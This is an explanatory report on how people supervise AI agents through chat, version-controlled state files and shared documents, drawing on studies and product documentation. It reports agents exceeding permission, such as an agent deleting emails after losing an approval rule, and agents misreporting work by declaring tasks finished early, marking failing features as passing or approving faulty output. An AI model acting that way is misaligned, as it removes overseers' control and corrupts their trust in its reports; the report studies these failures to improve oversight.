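# Chat, files and shared documents as interfaces for supervising AI agents

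## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, a browser or a command line. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to fix failing software tests runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the files at fault, and runs the tests again. A supervisor still has to set the task, follow the work, correct it, and accept or reject the result. Much of the research on this role concerns software developers, who use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

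Supervisors direct and watch agents through a conversation, a set of task records, or the documents the agent is working on. The choice of interface affects how easily a supervisor can inspect the work, how much of its state remains when the agent stops, and how hard the work is to hand over.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the computer such as the current folder, and the user's message. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The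 cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while its closing message may be one line reporting that a file now exists. A supervisor who reads only that message has seen only the agent's account of the work. The supervisor also cannot review all the steps in advance, because the model picks each action based on the result of the last one.

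In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) list human oversight among the properties that distinguish agents, along with sharing initiative between person and machine, acting in an environment and working in many steps. They count a system as an agent if it has at least some of these properties.

### What the model knows in each session

Everything a model can consider at one time has to fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models hold up to one million tokens and some of its other models 200,000. Instructions, messages, tool descriptions, tool results, images, documents and the model's own output, including its reasoning, all take up space. Accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, so a larger window is only a partial remedy. When a long session nears the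 limit, many products use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter summary.

The model has general knowledge from its training but no memory of earlier requests. It can continue a conversation because the harness resends the conversation with each new request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the service through which programs reach the company's models, tells developers to send the full history every time. A trial feature lets the server hold the conversation instead, but the thread expires five minutes after the last request. The model works from the history it receives, whether or not that history is true, and the guide notes that developers can write some of the earlier replies themselves.

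A session is one continuous run of an agent, which ends when the agent stops, crashes or closes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversation. The program saves a transcript of every session and loads it into the new run if the user chooses to resume the old session. Otherwise, the new session starts with whatever the harness loads. In Claude Code, that includes an instruction file written by the user and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of notes the agent saved from earlier work.

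Long jobs therefore depend on task state, which is the record of what there is to do, what the agent has finished, what is blocked and what people have decided. Engineers at Anthropic described an experiment in which one agent split a product specification into a task list. A second agent then built the features one at a time and left artifacts that carried context into the next session.

In a hypothetical example, an agent spends three days updating a 60-page safety manual, a spreadsheet of figures and the script that builds the PDF. On day one, the supervisor says that the evacuation limits in chapter 4 must not change. By that evening, the task state includes the sections the agent has revised, the figures it has yet to update and the rule about chapter 4. If the agent starts a new session on day two, it can take the rule into account only if something puts the rule into its context window.

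### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Many teams keep both the work and the records in Git, a version control system that software developers use to track changes to files. Each commit stores a snapshot of all the files, and Git can show the difference, or diff, between any two snapshots. According to Git's documentation, a commit is very hard to lose, and Git detects any alteration to stored contents. This protection doesn't cover uncommitted changes. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it enters the shared version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page shows a conversation, the list of commits, the results of automated checks and a diff on which reviewers can comment line by line. If the safety manual is in plain text, a diff between the first and last commits would show whether any line of chapter 4 had changed.

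### The supervisor's five jobs

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, divided the supervision of machines into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tested how well this fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervise. The resulting model has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the files that guide later work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) draws on the same tradition for people who run several coding agents at once. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors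 also work, and identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards.

To compare interfaces, this report divides the supervisor's work into five jobs: stating the task, following progress, steering the agent, checking the result and resuming later.

Stating the task now includes much of what Sheridan called teaching. A coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the plan is also the instruction, whereas an autopilot needs its orders in a form it can execute. One of the developers Park and colleagues observed writes down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. Another, in an online discussion, described a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may alter, the behaviour to expect and what the agent must not touch. The rule about chapter 4 belongs in such a contract. Judging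 how much to spell out is the hard part. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues told agents to use Python even where that seemed obvious, and others found that agents misread the developers' goals when a plan left too much open.

Following progress can mean reading the agent's commands, file changes and reasoning as they appear. Few of those interviewees did this. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the authors suspect this was because their tasks were small and finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. A year later, in Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues collected, a developer wrote of leaving agents to run "for days without interruption". Nobody watches a run that long from start to finish. Supervisors have to come back and catch up, so they need a good record more than a live view.

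Steering is correcting or redirecting an agent while it is working. In Claude Code, the supervisor can press a key to stop the agent at once, or type a correction, which the agent reads as soon as its current tool calls finish. A correction may not work. A developer in the Microsoft study found that better context did not fix an agent that had gone wrong, and that it was necessary to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. Claude Code also copies each file before editing it so that the supervisor can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

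Developers seem to be most concerned with checking the result. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision in a sample of 30 Reddit threads; 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. What developers write about may differ from how they spend their time, but review was also the form of oversight that came up most in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. One reason is that a correction may alter passages that were right before, so some developers reread everything after each round. Automated checks do some of this work. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code recommends giving the agent a check it can run, such as a set of software tests, because otherwise the agent alone decides when it has finished. In the constructed example, a test could establish that the script builds a PDF, but not that a rewritten paragraph on evacuation is good advice.

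Resuming later means picking up unfinished work after a night, a crash or a change of staff. The research covers this less thoroughly. In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor learns from one job and plans the next one better. Park and colleagues found that developers now write some of what they learn into files, where the agent can use it too. But they watched each developer for a single sitting, and neither their seven stages nor the four forms of oversight include returning to an unfinished job days later.

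### Three places to keep task state

The three kinds of interface differ in where task state is stored. In a chat thread, it is stored in the conversation, with requests, decisions and progress reports scattered through the messages in chronological order. The second kind stores it in a separate record. This may be a state file, such as a plan, progress log or list of requirements, or a blackboard, a shared record that several agents use to coordinate. The idea of a blackboard predates today's language models. In an asset-centred workspace, task state is stored in and around the things the agent is producing, with instructions and comments attached to the documents, spreadsheets or designs.

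For the safety manual, the three arrangements would look like this on the morning of day three:

| Interface | Where the chapter 4 rule is | What the supervisor opens |
|---|---|---|
| Chat thread | In a message from day one | The conversation, at its latest message |
| Separate record | In a requirements file or an entry on a shared board | The list of finished and open items |
| Asset-centred workspace | In a comment attached to chapter 4 | The manual, with its changes and comments |

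Few real products fit a single row. Manus, a general-purpose agent that Shome and colleagues studied, combines a chat thread with a live view of the agent's computer and progress indicators. Claude Code is a conversation, but it also reads instruction files, keeps notes, publishes its output as web pages and offers an experimental mode in which a team of agents works from a shared task list. A pull request puts a conversation beside a diff. It is therefore more useful to ask which copy of the task state a product's next session will read, and which copy prevails if two disagree. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) explains the mixing by arguing that once an agent works in a lasting workspace, the interface has to support setting the scope of the task, granting authority, monitoring, intervening and accepting the result, as well as exchanging messages.

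### Three measures for comparing them

Inspectability is how easily a supervisor can find out what an agent did and whether the work is right. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, already display raw action traces, tool use and file changes, but argues that this visibility does not by itself make oversight effective. It recommends that interfaces relate the agent's behaviour to the user's expectations of how the agent should do the task. By that standard, a complete log of the work on the manual is inadequate if the supervisor cannot find the one altered limit in it. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents an interface for watching long-running agents, calls observability a precondition for trusting delegated work, though its user study was small and the participants were similar to one another.

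State persistence is whether task state outlasts the session. State can be saved without being loaded into the next session. For example, Claude Code saves the first day's transcript to disk, but the agent starts the second day without it unless someone resumes the old session. Only the supervisor can use a record that the agent does not load, and must then repeat its contents to the agent.

Ease of delegation is how little effort it takes to hand work over, including explaining the task, answering the agent's questions and reading its reports. Shome and colleagues asked 31 people who were new to agents to plan a holiday, make slides or budget for their own development with Manus or OpenAI's Operator. An overwhelming volume of communication was among the five main barriers they met. Both products took instructions through a chat box, and the study had no other interface for comparison, so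 its results do not show how much of the burden came from chat rather than from delegation itself.

An arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on another. Typing the chapter 4 rule into a chat takes a few seconds. Putting it in a requirements file takes longer, and the extra effort helps only if a later session reads the file.

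## Supervising through a chat thread

Most people first meet agents in a chat thread, because the box that takes a question can also take a job.

### From request to closing report

In the hypothetical safety manual job, the supervisor starts day one by sending the agent a message with the manual, the spreadsheet and the script attached. The supervisor asks the agent to update the text to match the new figures and get the PDF building again, and adds that the evacuation limits in chapter 4 must not change. The agent may start at once or first ask questions, such as whether photo captions count as text, and each answer becomes another message in the thread.

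Some products let the supervisor approve a plan before the agent starts work. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the version of Claude that operates a web browser gained this option in November 2025. After the person approves the plan, the agent carries it out without asking again until it has finished. Reviewing a plan lets the supervisor correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but a plan can cover only what somebody already knows. Jacob Lauritzen, chief technology officer of Legora, which sells an AI workspace to law firms, gives the example of a report on a company's employment contracts in a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Agents need more than a chat* (2026). One contract may contain an unusual clause that nobody notices until the agent reads it, so the supervisor and the agent can't settle in advance how to treat it.

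Questions therefore also come up during a run. The agent can stop and ask, which holds up the work if the supervisor is away. When Anthropic brought Cowork, its agent for office work, to phones in July 2026, it let the agent ask users such questions there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web*. Lauritzen prefers that the agent make a provisional decision, log it and carry on, so that the person can reverse it later. This works for decisions that are easy to undo. An agent could safely guess at the style of a heading in the manual, but not at whether to send the manual to the printer.

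As the agent works, the thread gains a line for each file it reads, command it runs and edit it makes, often with some of its reasoning in between. The harness stops before certain actions and shows an approval prompt, but the supervisor can also interrupt at any time. When the agent finishes, it reports what it did, for example that it updated 14 sections and that the PDF builds. This is only the agent's account, so the supervisor has to open the manual to check whether chapter 4 is intact.

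### Approving and interrupting

An approval prompt shows the action the agent proposes, such as running a command or sending an email, and the harness does not carry it out until the person agrees. This is a firmer control than a request in the chat, such as "Leave chapter 4 alone", which the model may forget or misread. If chapter 4 is a separate file and the harness refuses all edits to it, the agent cannot change it with its editing tool, even if it forgets the request. AI Engineer draws the same distinction between requesting and enforcing a restriction.

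Approval requests take the supervisor's time. Lauritzen describes two extremes in Claude Code: an agent that asks permission for everything and gets little done, and one that runs with all checks off and might delete a production database. Products offer settings in between. In Anthropic's current interface, the user sets each conversation to Manual (the default) or Auto approval, according to Vonk's *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026). An organisation's administrators can also set policies that block a connection to an outside service or require approval for its use, according to Anthropic's help page *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*.

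Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of prompts. This may be because the agent mostly proposes sensible things, or because people have stopped reading. If they have stopped reading, a prompt protects the evacuation limits only if the supervisor happens to look closely at the one that matters.

A second Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had the program approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

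That seems plausible, and the two trends can be consistent. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt, while people who have turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. But the study compares people who chose to keep using the product with people who had just started, so it cannot establish that experience caused the change. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that people caught the errors that mattered, and even experienced users let about nine in ten turns finish without interrupting.

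The same study found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. So much of the steering in a chat thread starts with the agent, and depends on whether it detects its own uncertainty.

### Working out what the job is

A supervisor can start a chat with almost no preparation. They need no template, task board or folder of requirements, and their aim can still be vague. For example, "The manual is out of date and people find it confusing" is a reasonable first message, even though it would be a poor specification.

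The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan explained why conversation copes with such openings in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). People in a conversation keep adding to their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share. What one person says becomes part of it only once the other gives evidence of having understood, by nodding, answering in a way that fits, or repeating the point back. The two continue until they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Clark and Brennan called this grounding.

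They also held that people try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker need not work out a perfect sentence if a rough one and a quick question from the listener will do. This is the best argument for supervising by chat. If the agent replies to the vague opening by asking whether the problem is the wording or the order of the chapters, the supervisor may realise only then that it is the order. On a form with a "requirements" box, the supervisor would have had to give that answer before knowing it.

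The supervisor can also object to a draft in half a sentence, because the draft and the surrounding conversation provide the context. Unlike a spoken conversation, the thread leaves a written record, so either side can reread earlier messages.

Clark and Brennan's account also shows a weakness of chat. They list features of a medium that make grounding easier or harder, including whether both people can see the same things. Two editors at a desk can point at a paragraph, but in a plain chat thread the supervisor has to describe it, for example as "the second warning under the table of exits, the one about lifts". Each description takes effort and may identify the wrong passage.

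A supervisor can also infer less from an agent's agreement than from a person's. If a colleague correctly repeats the rule about chapter 4, the supervisor can usually assume that the colleague will remember it tomorrow. An agent's reply is good evidence that the model took account of the rule when it wrote that reply, but no evidence that the rule will be in the context window two hundred tool calls later.

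Experimental evidence suggests that models handle gradual explanation worse than people do. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at the start. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the broken-up wording accounted for little of the loss. The models tended to guess at what they had not yet been told, commit to an early answer, and build on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong.

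The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The simulated user also reveals facts on a schedule, whereas a real supervisor can notice a mistake and object. Still, the experiment suggests using chat to discover the requirements and then starting again with all of them in one message, which is much the same advice that Laban and colleagues give users. This makes chat less convenient, because someone has to write the specification that the conversation had let them skip.

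### How a thread loses an instruction

A thread keeps messages in chronological order, but a supervisor usually wants to know about a particular subject. By the evening of day one, the messages about chapter 4 might be the original rule, a question about units an hour later, and an afternoon remark about a missing diagram, with several hundred lines of actions in between. Searching for "chapter 4" finds only the messages that use those words, and no single place in the thread shows what currently applies to the chapter.

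Old instructions also stay in the thread beside the ones that replaced them. Suppose the supervisor first tells the agent to use the March figures, then to use the April figures in chapters 2 and 5, and then to "use April everywhere". All three messages look equally valid, so the agent has to infer that the third cancels the first two. It also has to decide whether "everywhere" includes the evacuation limits, which are figures too. The supervisor meant to keep the rule about chapter 4 but didn't think to repeat it. With a list of requirements, the supervisor would have changed the line about figures and seen the line about chapter 4 just below it.

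Compaction can remove the rule from the model's context altogether. When the context window fills up, a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier messages. A 60-page document at 500 words a page is 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, so reading it in full five times would fill a 200,000-token window even without any edits, commands or replies. If the summary is 4,000 tokens long, it is one-fiftieth the length of the messages it replaces.

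The rule about chapter 4 needs only about 20 tokens, so a summary would have room for it. But a summary tends to record what has happened and what comes next, so it can easily omit a prohibition that hasn't yet affected the work. The new context might begin with an accurate summary that leaves out the rule: "The user wants the April figures used everywhere. Chapters 1 to 3 are finished." The agent moves on to chapter 4, finds an evacuation time of eight minutes where the spreadsheet has ten, and changes it. Its closing report correctly states that all figures now match the spreadsheet.

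If the product keeps the whole thread on screen, the supervisor can still scroll up to the original rule and may have no reason to suspect that the model no longer receives it. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when the program compacts it, and advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file.

A long job may go through many compactions, and each one can drop a rule. After the first, each new summary draws on the previous one, so a dropped rule stays out unless somebody restates it or the agent comes across it elsewhere. If each compaction independently had a 95% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten (0.95^10). The 95% is only an illustration, and the true figure must vary with the model, the summary prompt and the supervisor's wording of the rule.

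In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails without approval. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting mail. Yue's orders to stop, sent from a phone, had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the deletions. This is one user's diagnosis and doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the lost instruction was the one requiring approval, and it existed only as words in the conversation. An approval prompt enforced by the harness would have survived the compaction.

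Compaction solved a real problem. Before November 2025, long conversations in the Claude app could run into a length limit. Anthropic then began summarising earlier messages automatically, which it said allowed conversations of unlimited length, with some exceptions. The old limit was a nuisance, but users could see it, and people who had to open a new chat knew they had to explain the job again. Automatic compaction removes that interruption, so users are no longer reminded to repeat instructions such as the rule about chapter 4.

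### The case against chat, and the return to it

Lauritzen's talk opens with a similar failure. A lawyer asks an agent for a contract and receives it after thirty minutes, but clause three looks wrong. The lawyer points this out, and the agent agrees and goes back to work. The program compacts the conversation, and the agent delivers a new contract. The lawyer now has to review the whole document again, because clause four may have changed too.

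Lauritzen's explanation is that a large job branches. The report on employment contracts involves background research, several checks on each contract, and drafting, each with its own decisions. A chat puts all these decisions in a single sequence. If the agent has fifty questions, each about a different clause, the supervisor has to work out the context of each one before answering. Lauritzen would rather have people and agents work together in documents and tables, where a question appears beside the clause it concerns. Legora sells such a workspace, and the talk offers examples but no measurements. Still, the clause-four problem is real, because asking the agent in a chat message to fix clause three does not stop it from editing other clauses.

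A few months after the talk, Anthropic, a much larger company, seemed to move the other way. It had kept its chatbot and Cowork apart. Its tutorial from that period, *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, called chat "a conversation you steer turn by turn" and Cowork a delegation, in which the user describes a goal and comes back to a finished result. When Anthropic introduced Cowork in January 2026, it compared using the tool to leaving notes for a colleague rather than exchanging questions and answers (Fortune, 2026).

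On 16 September 2026 Anthropic merged chat and Cowork, so users no longer choose a mode. Every conversation starts as a chat and becomes a Cowork session in the same thread when a task needs to run code or work with files. Anthropic says that each of these chats gets its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in the company's cloud. The machine stops after a few idle minutes and its disk is saved, so the user can continue later from another device. The environment expires 30 days after it is created, so it is a poor place to keep the only copy of a manual.

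The merged version went first to individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic extended it to large organisations on 23 October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026), and it became the default for Team plans on 1 December. Anthropic will retire the separate interfaces on 1 February 2027 and plans no additions to them before then except new models.

According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface*, the company said it made the change because customers struggled to know which tab to use for a given task, which is a problem with starting work. In the Enterprise announcement, one customer's finance chief says that less than ten minutes of prompting produced a report on public funding that would have taken staff weeks. This is weak evidence because the seller chose the testimonial, but it is relevant, since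 a merged chat probably does make work easier to hand over. The testimonial does not show how long the staff spent checking the report, or what they would have missed.

Anthropic also combined chat with documents that users could edit directly. From June 2026, a draft written by Claude opened beside the conversation, and the user could highlight a passage and type the change there. Anthropic advertised this as doing away with "re-describing paragraphs in chat", which is almost exactly Lauritzen's complaint. The September release added directly editable documents, slides and designs to every conversation. Lauritzen wants to keep the chat box for giving instructions but objects to making it the whole workspace. Both approaches use conversation for instructions and let the supervisor inspect something other than the conversation.

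They differ over where the job is kept. In the merged Claude, a supervisor still reopens the thread on day two, and an instruction typed there is as likely to be lost in compaction as before. More people may keep a three-day job's rules in the chat now that it is easier to start the job there.

### One conversation over many threads

Anthropic also introduced Claude Code Projects that September. A project used to be a folder of files, instructions and separate chats. The full title of Anthropic's announcement, *Projects redesigned*, describes the change as "from folder to conversation". Anthropic's documentation index describes the redesigned project as a stream of related tasks that the user hands over in one conversation and Claude runs as parallel cloud sessions, with shared repositories, instructions and memory.

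*Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes the main conversation in Claude Projects as a coordinator. The coordinator divides a goal into threads, gives each to a full Claude Code session, and reviews the results. Each session has its own copy of the files and its own Git branch, a separate line of changes. The threads keep running after the user closes the laptop. *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Overview pane that shows which threads have finished and which need the user. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel AI Workers Hands-Free* reports that, in a later update, the coordinator began posting the threads' progress in the main chat.

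According to KIberblick's *Claude Projects* (2026), threads can deliver finished code through pull requests instead of the conversation, and may open one without being asked for a specific change such as a bug fix. They then watch the pull request, respond to reviewers' comments and push corrections when an automated check fails. A supervisor can ask for different behavior in the project's instructions. By the end of November, Anthropic had opened the beta to Team and Enterprise plans, though each project still belongs to one person.

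The design partly addresses the complaint about order. If one thread handles the script for the PDF and another handles the chapters, each stays mostly on one subject, and a supervisor with a question about the script knows where to look. The details of every edit also stay out of the coordinator's context window, so the main conversation should need compaction less often. On day two, an overview of unfinished threads is a better place to start than the last message of a long chat.

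However, when the supervisor tells the coordinator the rule about chapter 4, it now has to reach both the thread that edits the chapter and the thread that checks every figure against the spreadsheet. Nobody might think to send it to the checking thread. Both threads would receive the rule if it were in the shared project instructions. A remark in the main conversation will reach them only if the coordinator passes it on or saves it to the shared memory.

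Churchill, whose company had run a similar home-made system for months, found that the tool for launching parallel agents took a weekend to build, and that the lasting problem was keeping their shared information correct. The essay imagines a release that moves to Friday and then to the following Tuesday, with only one thread receiving the second update. If ten threads work from the same outdated fact, someone has to inspect ten branches. Churchill's advice includes keeping a log of what each thread was told. The essay gives no error counts, but the advice follows from the design, because without such a log a supervisor who finds a changed evacuation limit cannot tell whether the agent ignored the rule or never received it.

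### Agents in team channels

Since June 2026, teams have also been able to bring Claude into conversations in Slack, a workplace messaging service, through a feature called Claude Tag. Someone mentions the agent in a channel and gives it a task that colleagues can see. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes the company's own use of such agents, which work with many people at once and have their own credentials and memory.

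The main change from a private chat is that colleagues and agents work in shared threads, so anyone can pick up where a colleague stopped. If the supervisor of the safety manual falls ill on day two, a deputy can read the exchange and continue without using the supervisor's account. The agent can also search other channels, documents and meeting notes, and may find a decision that nobody thought to include in the request.

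This works only for what people write in places the agent can read. Anthropic tells its teams to make channels public within the company by default, because an agent has no access to private messages or conversations in the corridor. If the fire officer explains the reason for the evacuation limits over lunch, the agent won't have that information. Open channels also let several people instruct the same agent, and two of them may disagree. Anthropic therefore writes down which person and which agent is responsible for what. That list settles who may change the rule about chapter 4, as long as the agent has read it.

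Messages in a busy channel also compete for people's attention. Anthropic describes an engineering leader who used several agents to work through a large backlog. At first people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that needed a human, then taught the agents to bring them such decisions directly. Later the leader had the agents limit how much any one person saw at once, repeat the background each time they asked something, and collect their questions so that people could answer them in one pass. Some teams at the company have an agent whose only job is to choose which messages should reach a human.

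Batching reduces interruptions, and repeating the background addresses part of Lauritzen's objection to fifty questions in a row. But batching also gives the agents more control over what their supervisors see. An agent that has lost the rule about chapter 4 will not put the new evacuation time on the list of questions, because it sees no reason to ask.

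## Keeping task state in files under version control

An agent can keep its task state in files instead of relying on a conversation, and read them at the start of each new session before it does any work. If the files are in Git, the supervisor can read them too and see what changed in each session.

### Anthropic's design of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long agent job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The company's engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading coding model, to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, and ran it in a loop with compaction. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once, run out of context partway through, and leave the next session to decipher half-built, undocumented features. Later in a project, a new session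 would sometimes see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's remedy begins with a first session that prepares the project. The agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress log, and a list of everything the finished application must do, then makes a first Git commit. In later sessions, the agent can run the application without working out how, and can read the log and commit history instead of guessing what was done earlier. For the chat website, the list held more than 200 requirements, all initially marked as failing so that the agent could later see how much remained and would be less likely to stop early.

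One requirement is that the "new chat" button creates a fresh conversation. Its entry, which Anthropic gives in full, has a description, five steps for checking the button, and a "passes" field set to false. Later sessions may change only that field. The prompt includes a strongly worded warning not to delete or edit the checks, because doing so could leave features missing or faulty.

The list is in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. Anthropic chose it because the model was less likely to improperly alter or overwrite JSON than Markdown, the lightly formatted text that people often use for notes. The company published no figures for this. Two of its staff, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format alone doesn't prevent destructive edits.

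In a later session, the agent starts by reading the log, the recent commits and the list. It runs the script and tests the basic functions to catch anything the last session broke before building on it. Then it chooses the most important failing requirement, builds that one feature, tests it, commits the code with a descriptive message, marks the requirement as passing and adds a summary to the log. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of context halfway. If a change breaks the application, the agent can use the commits to revert to the last version that worked.

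Claude tended to mark a feature as complete after checking the code in isolation, even when the feature failed for someone using the website. Anthropic gave it a tool for operating a web browser and told it to test as a user would, which the company says improved results dramatically. The agent still couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

The article gives no success rates and doesn't compare the full design with versions missing one part, so it can't establish how much the files contributed. The method is also slow. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, appears to follow Anthropic's demonstration code, and according to its description, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one requirement per session, 200 requirements would take 17 to 50 hours.

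### What the 2026 follow-up changed

*Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes a harness with three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator builds the product, and an evaluator operates it in a browser and reports faults. The agents communicate through files. One agent writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one.

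The planner avoids technical detail because a mistake in the specification would carry into everything the generator built from it. Prabaker and Wilson say the earlier list had this drawback, since its hundreds of features could commit later sessions to bad design decisions. In the new version, the generator and evaluator agree on a contract before each stage that states what the generator will build and how the evaluator will test it. The contract for one part of a game-making application had 27 criteria. A supervisor who wants to know what "finished" means has to read these contracts as well as the specification.

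Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. At first, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer running the project had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its judgments were reasonable.

The engineer compared the harness with an ordinary single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a game maker, using Opus 4.5 each time. Prabaker and Wilson report that the harness took about six hours and $200, which Anthropic says is more than 20 times what the single agent cost. The single agent's application looked plausible, but characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. In the harness's version, the engineer could move the character and play, but a wall too high to jump soon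 blocked the way.

The engineer then began removing parts of the harness. The 2025 harness had cleared the context window between sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up hastily as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. This behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so the new harness could run as one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluation to the end. This version built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

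These are single runs, judged by the person who designed the harness. The game-maker comparison also varied the planning, testing and budget, so it can't show that the files made the difference. But the agents kept using shared files after newer models had made the resets and stages unnecessary.

### Instructions, plans, logs and decisions

State files hold several kinds of record, which change at different rates:

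| Record | What it holds | When it changes | Example from the safety manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Rules and commands for every job in the project | Rarely, often after a repeated correction | "Give all times in minutes" |
| Plan | The work in this job and how to check it | When the scope changes or an item is finished | "Chapters 5 to 9: use the April figures" |
| Progress log | What each session did, including what failed | At least once a session | "Finished chapters 1 to 3" |
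| Decision record | What somebody decided, when and why | When somebody makes or replaces a decision | "Use the April figures, because the March survey missed a stair" |

Standing instructions usually go in a file called AGENTS.md, which many coding agents read, or CLAUDE.md, its equivalent for Claude Code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites figures showing that more than 60,000 open-source repositories include such a file. A project can have several. In teaching slides from UT Austin, a top-level file holds commands, conventions and safety rules for the whole repository, and files inside particular folders hold local warnings.

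Decision records explain why a project is set up as it is. For example, ras-commander's *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) describes how one software project supports both Claude Code and Codex. It lists the decision as accepted on 25 April 2026. Under that decision, the AGENTS.md files hold the shared rules, while the CLAUDE.md files load those rules into Claude Code and add notes specific to it. Without this division, the project could end up with two sets of instructions that gradually diverge.

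A useful log includes failures, because the finished work rarely shows what somebody tried and abandoned. In another experiment, Anthropic observed that Claude often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks when stuck on a bug.

The rule about chapter 4 belongs at the top of the plan if it applies only to this update. If nobody may ever change the evacuation limits without approval, the rule belongs in the standing instructions, where an agent fixing a typo next year would also receive it.

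### The repository as the system of record

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how an OpenAI team took this approach further, using Codex to build a software product over five months without anyone writing code by hand. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the repository reached about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time manual coding would have, though the team had no comparison project.

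The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up so much of the context window that the agent missed important constraints, and it marked so many things as important that the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered. Rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining them, and the file was hard to check automatically. The engineers cut it to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of documents. Small changes now get a temporary plan, while complex ones get a permanent plan with a log of progress and decisions. The team keeps active plans separate from completed ones.

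Lopopolo calls the folder the system of record, meaning the version that prevails if others differ. The team's agents can't use what they can't read while they work, including chat threads, Google Docs and what people remember, so the team writes decisions from Slack discussions into the repository. This takes more effort than letting agents search the channels, as Anthropic's teams do, but it leaves one current version of each decision.

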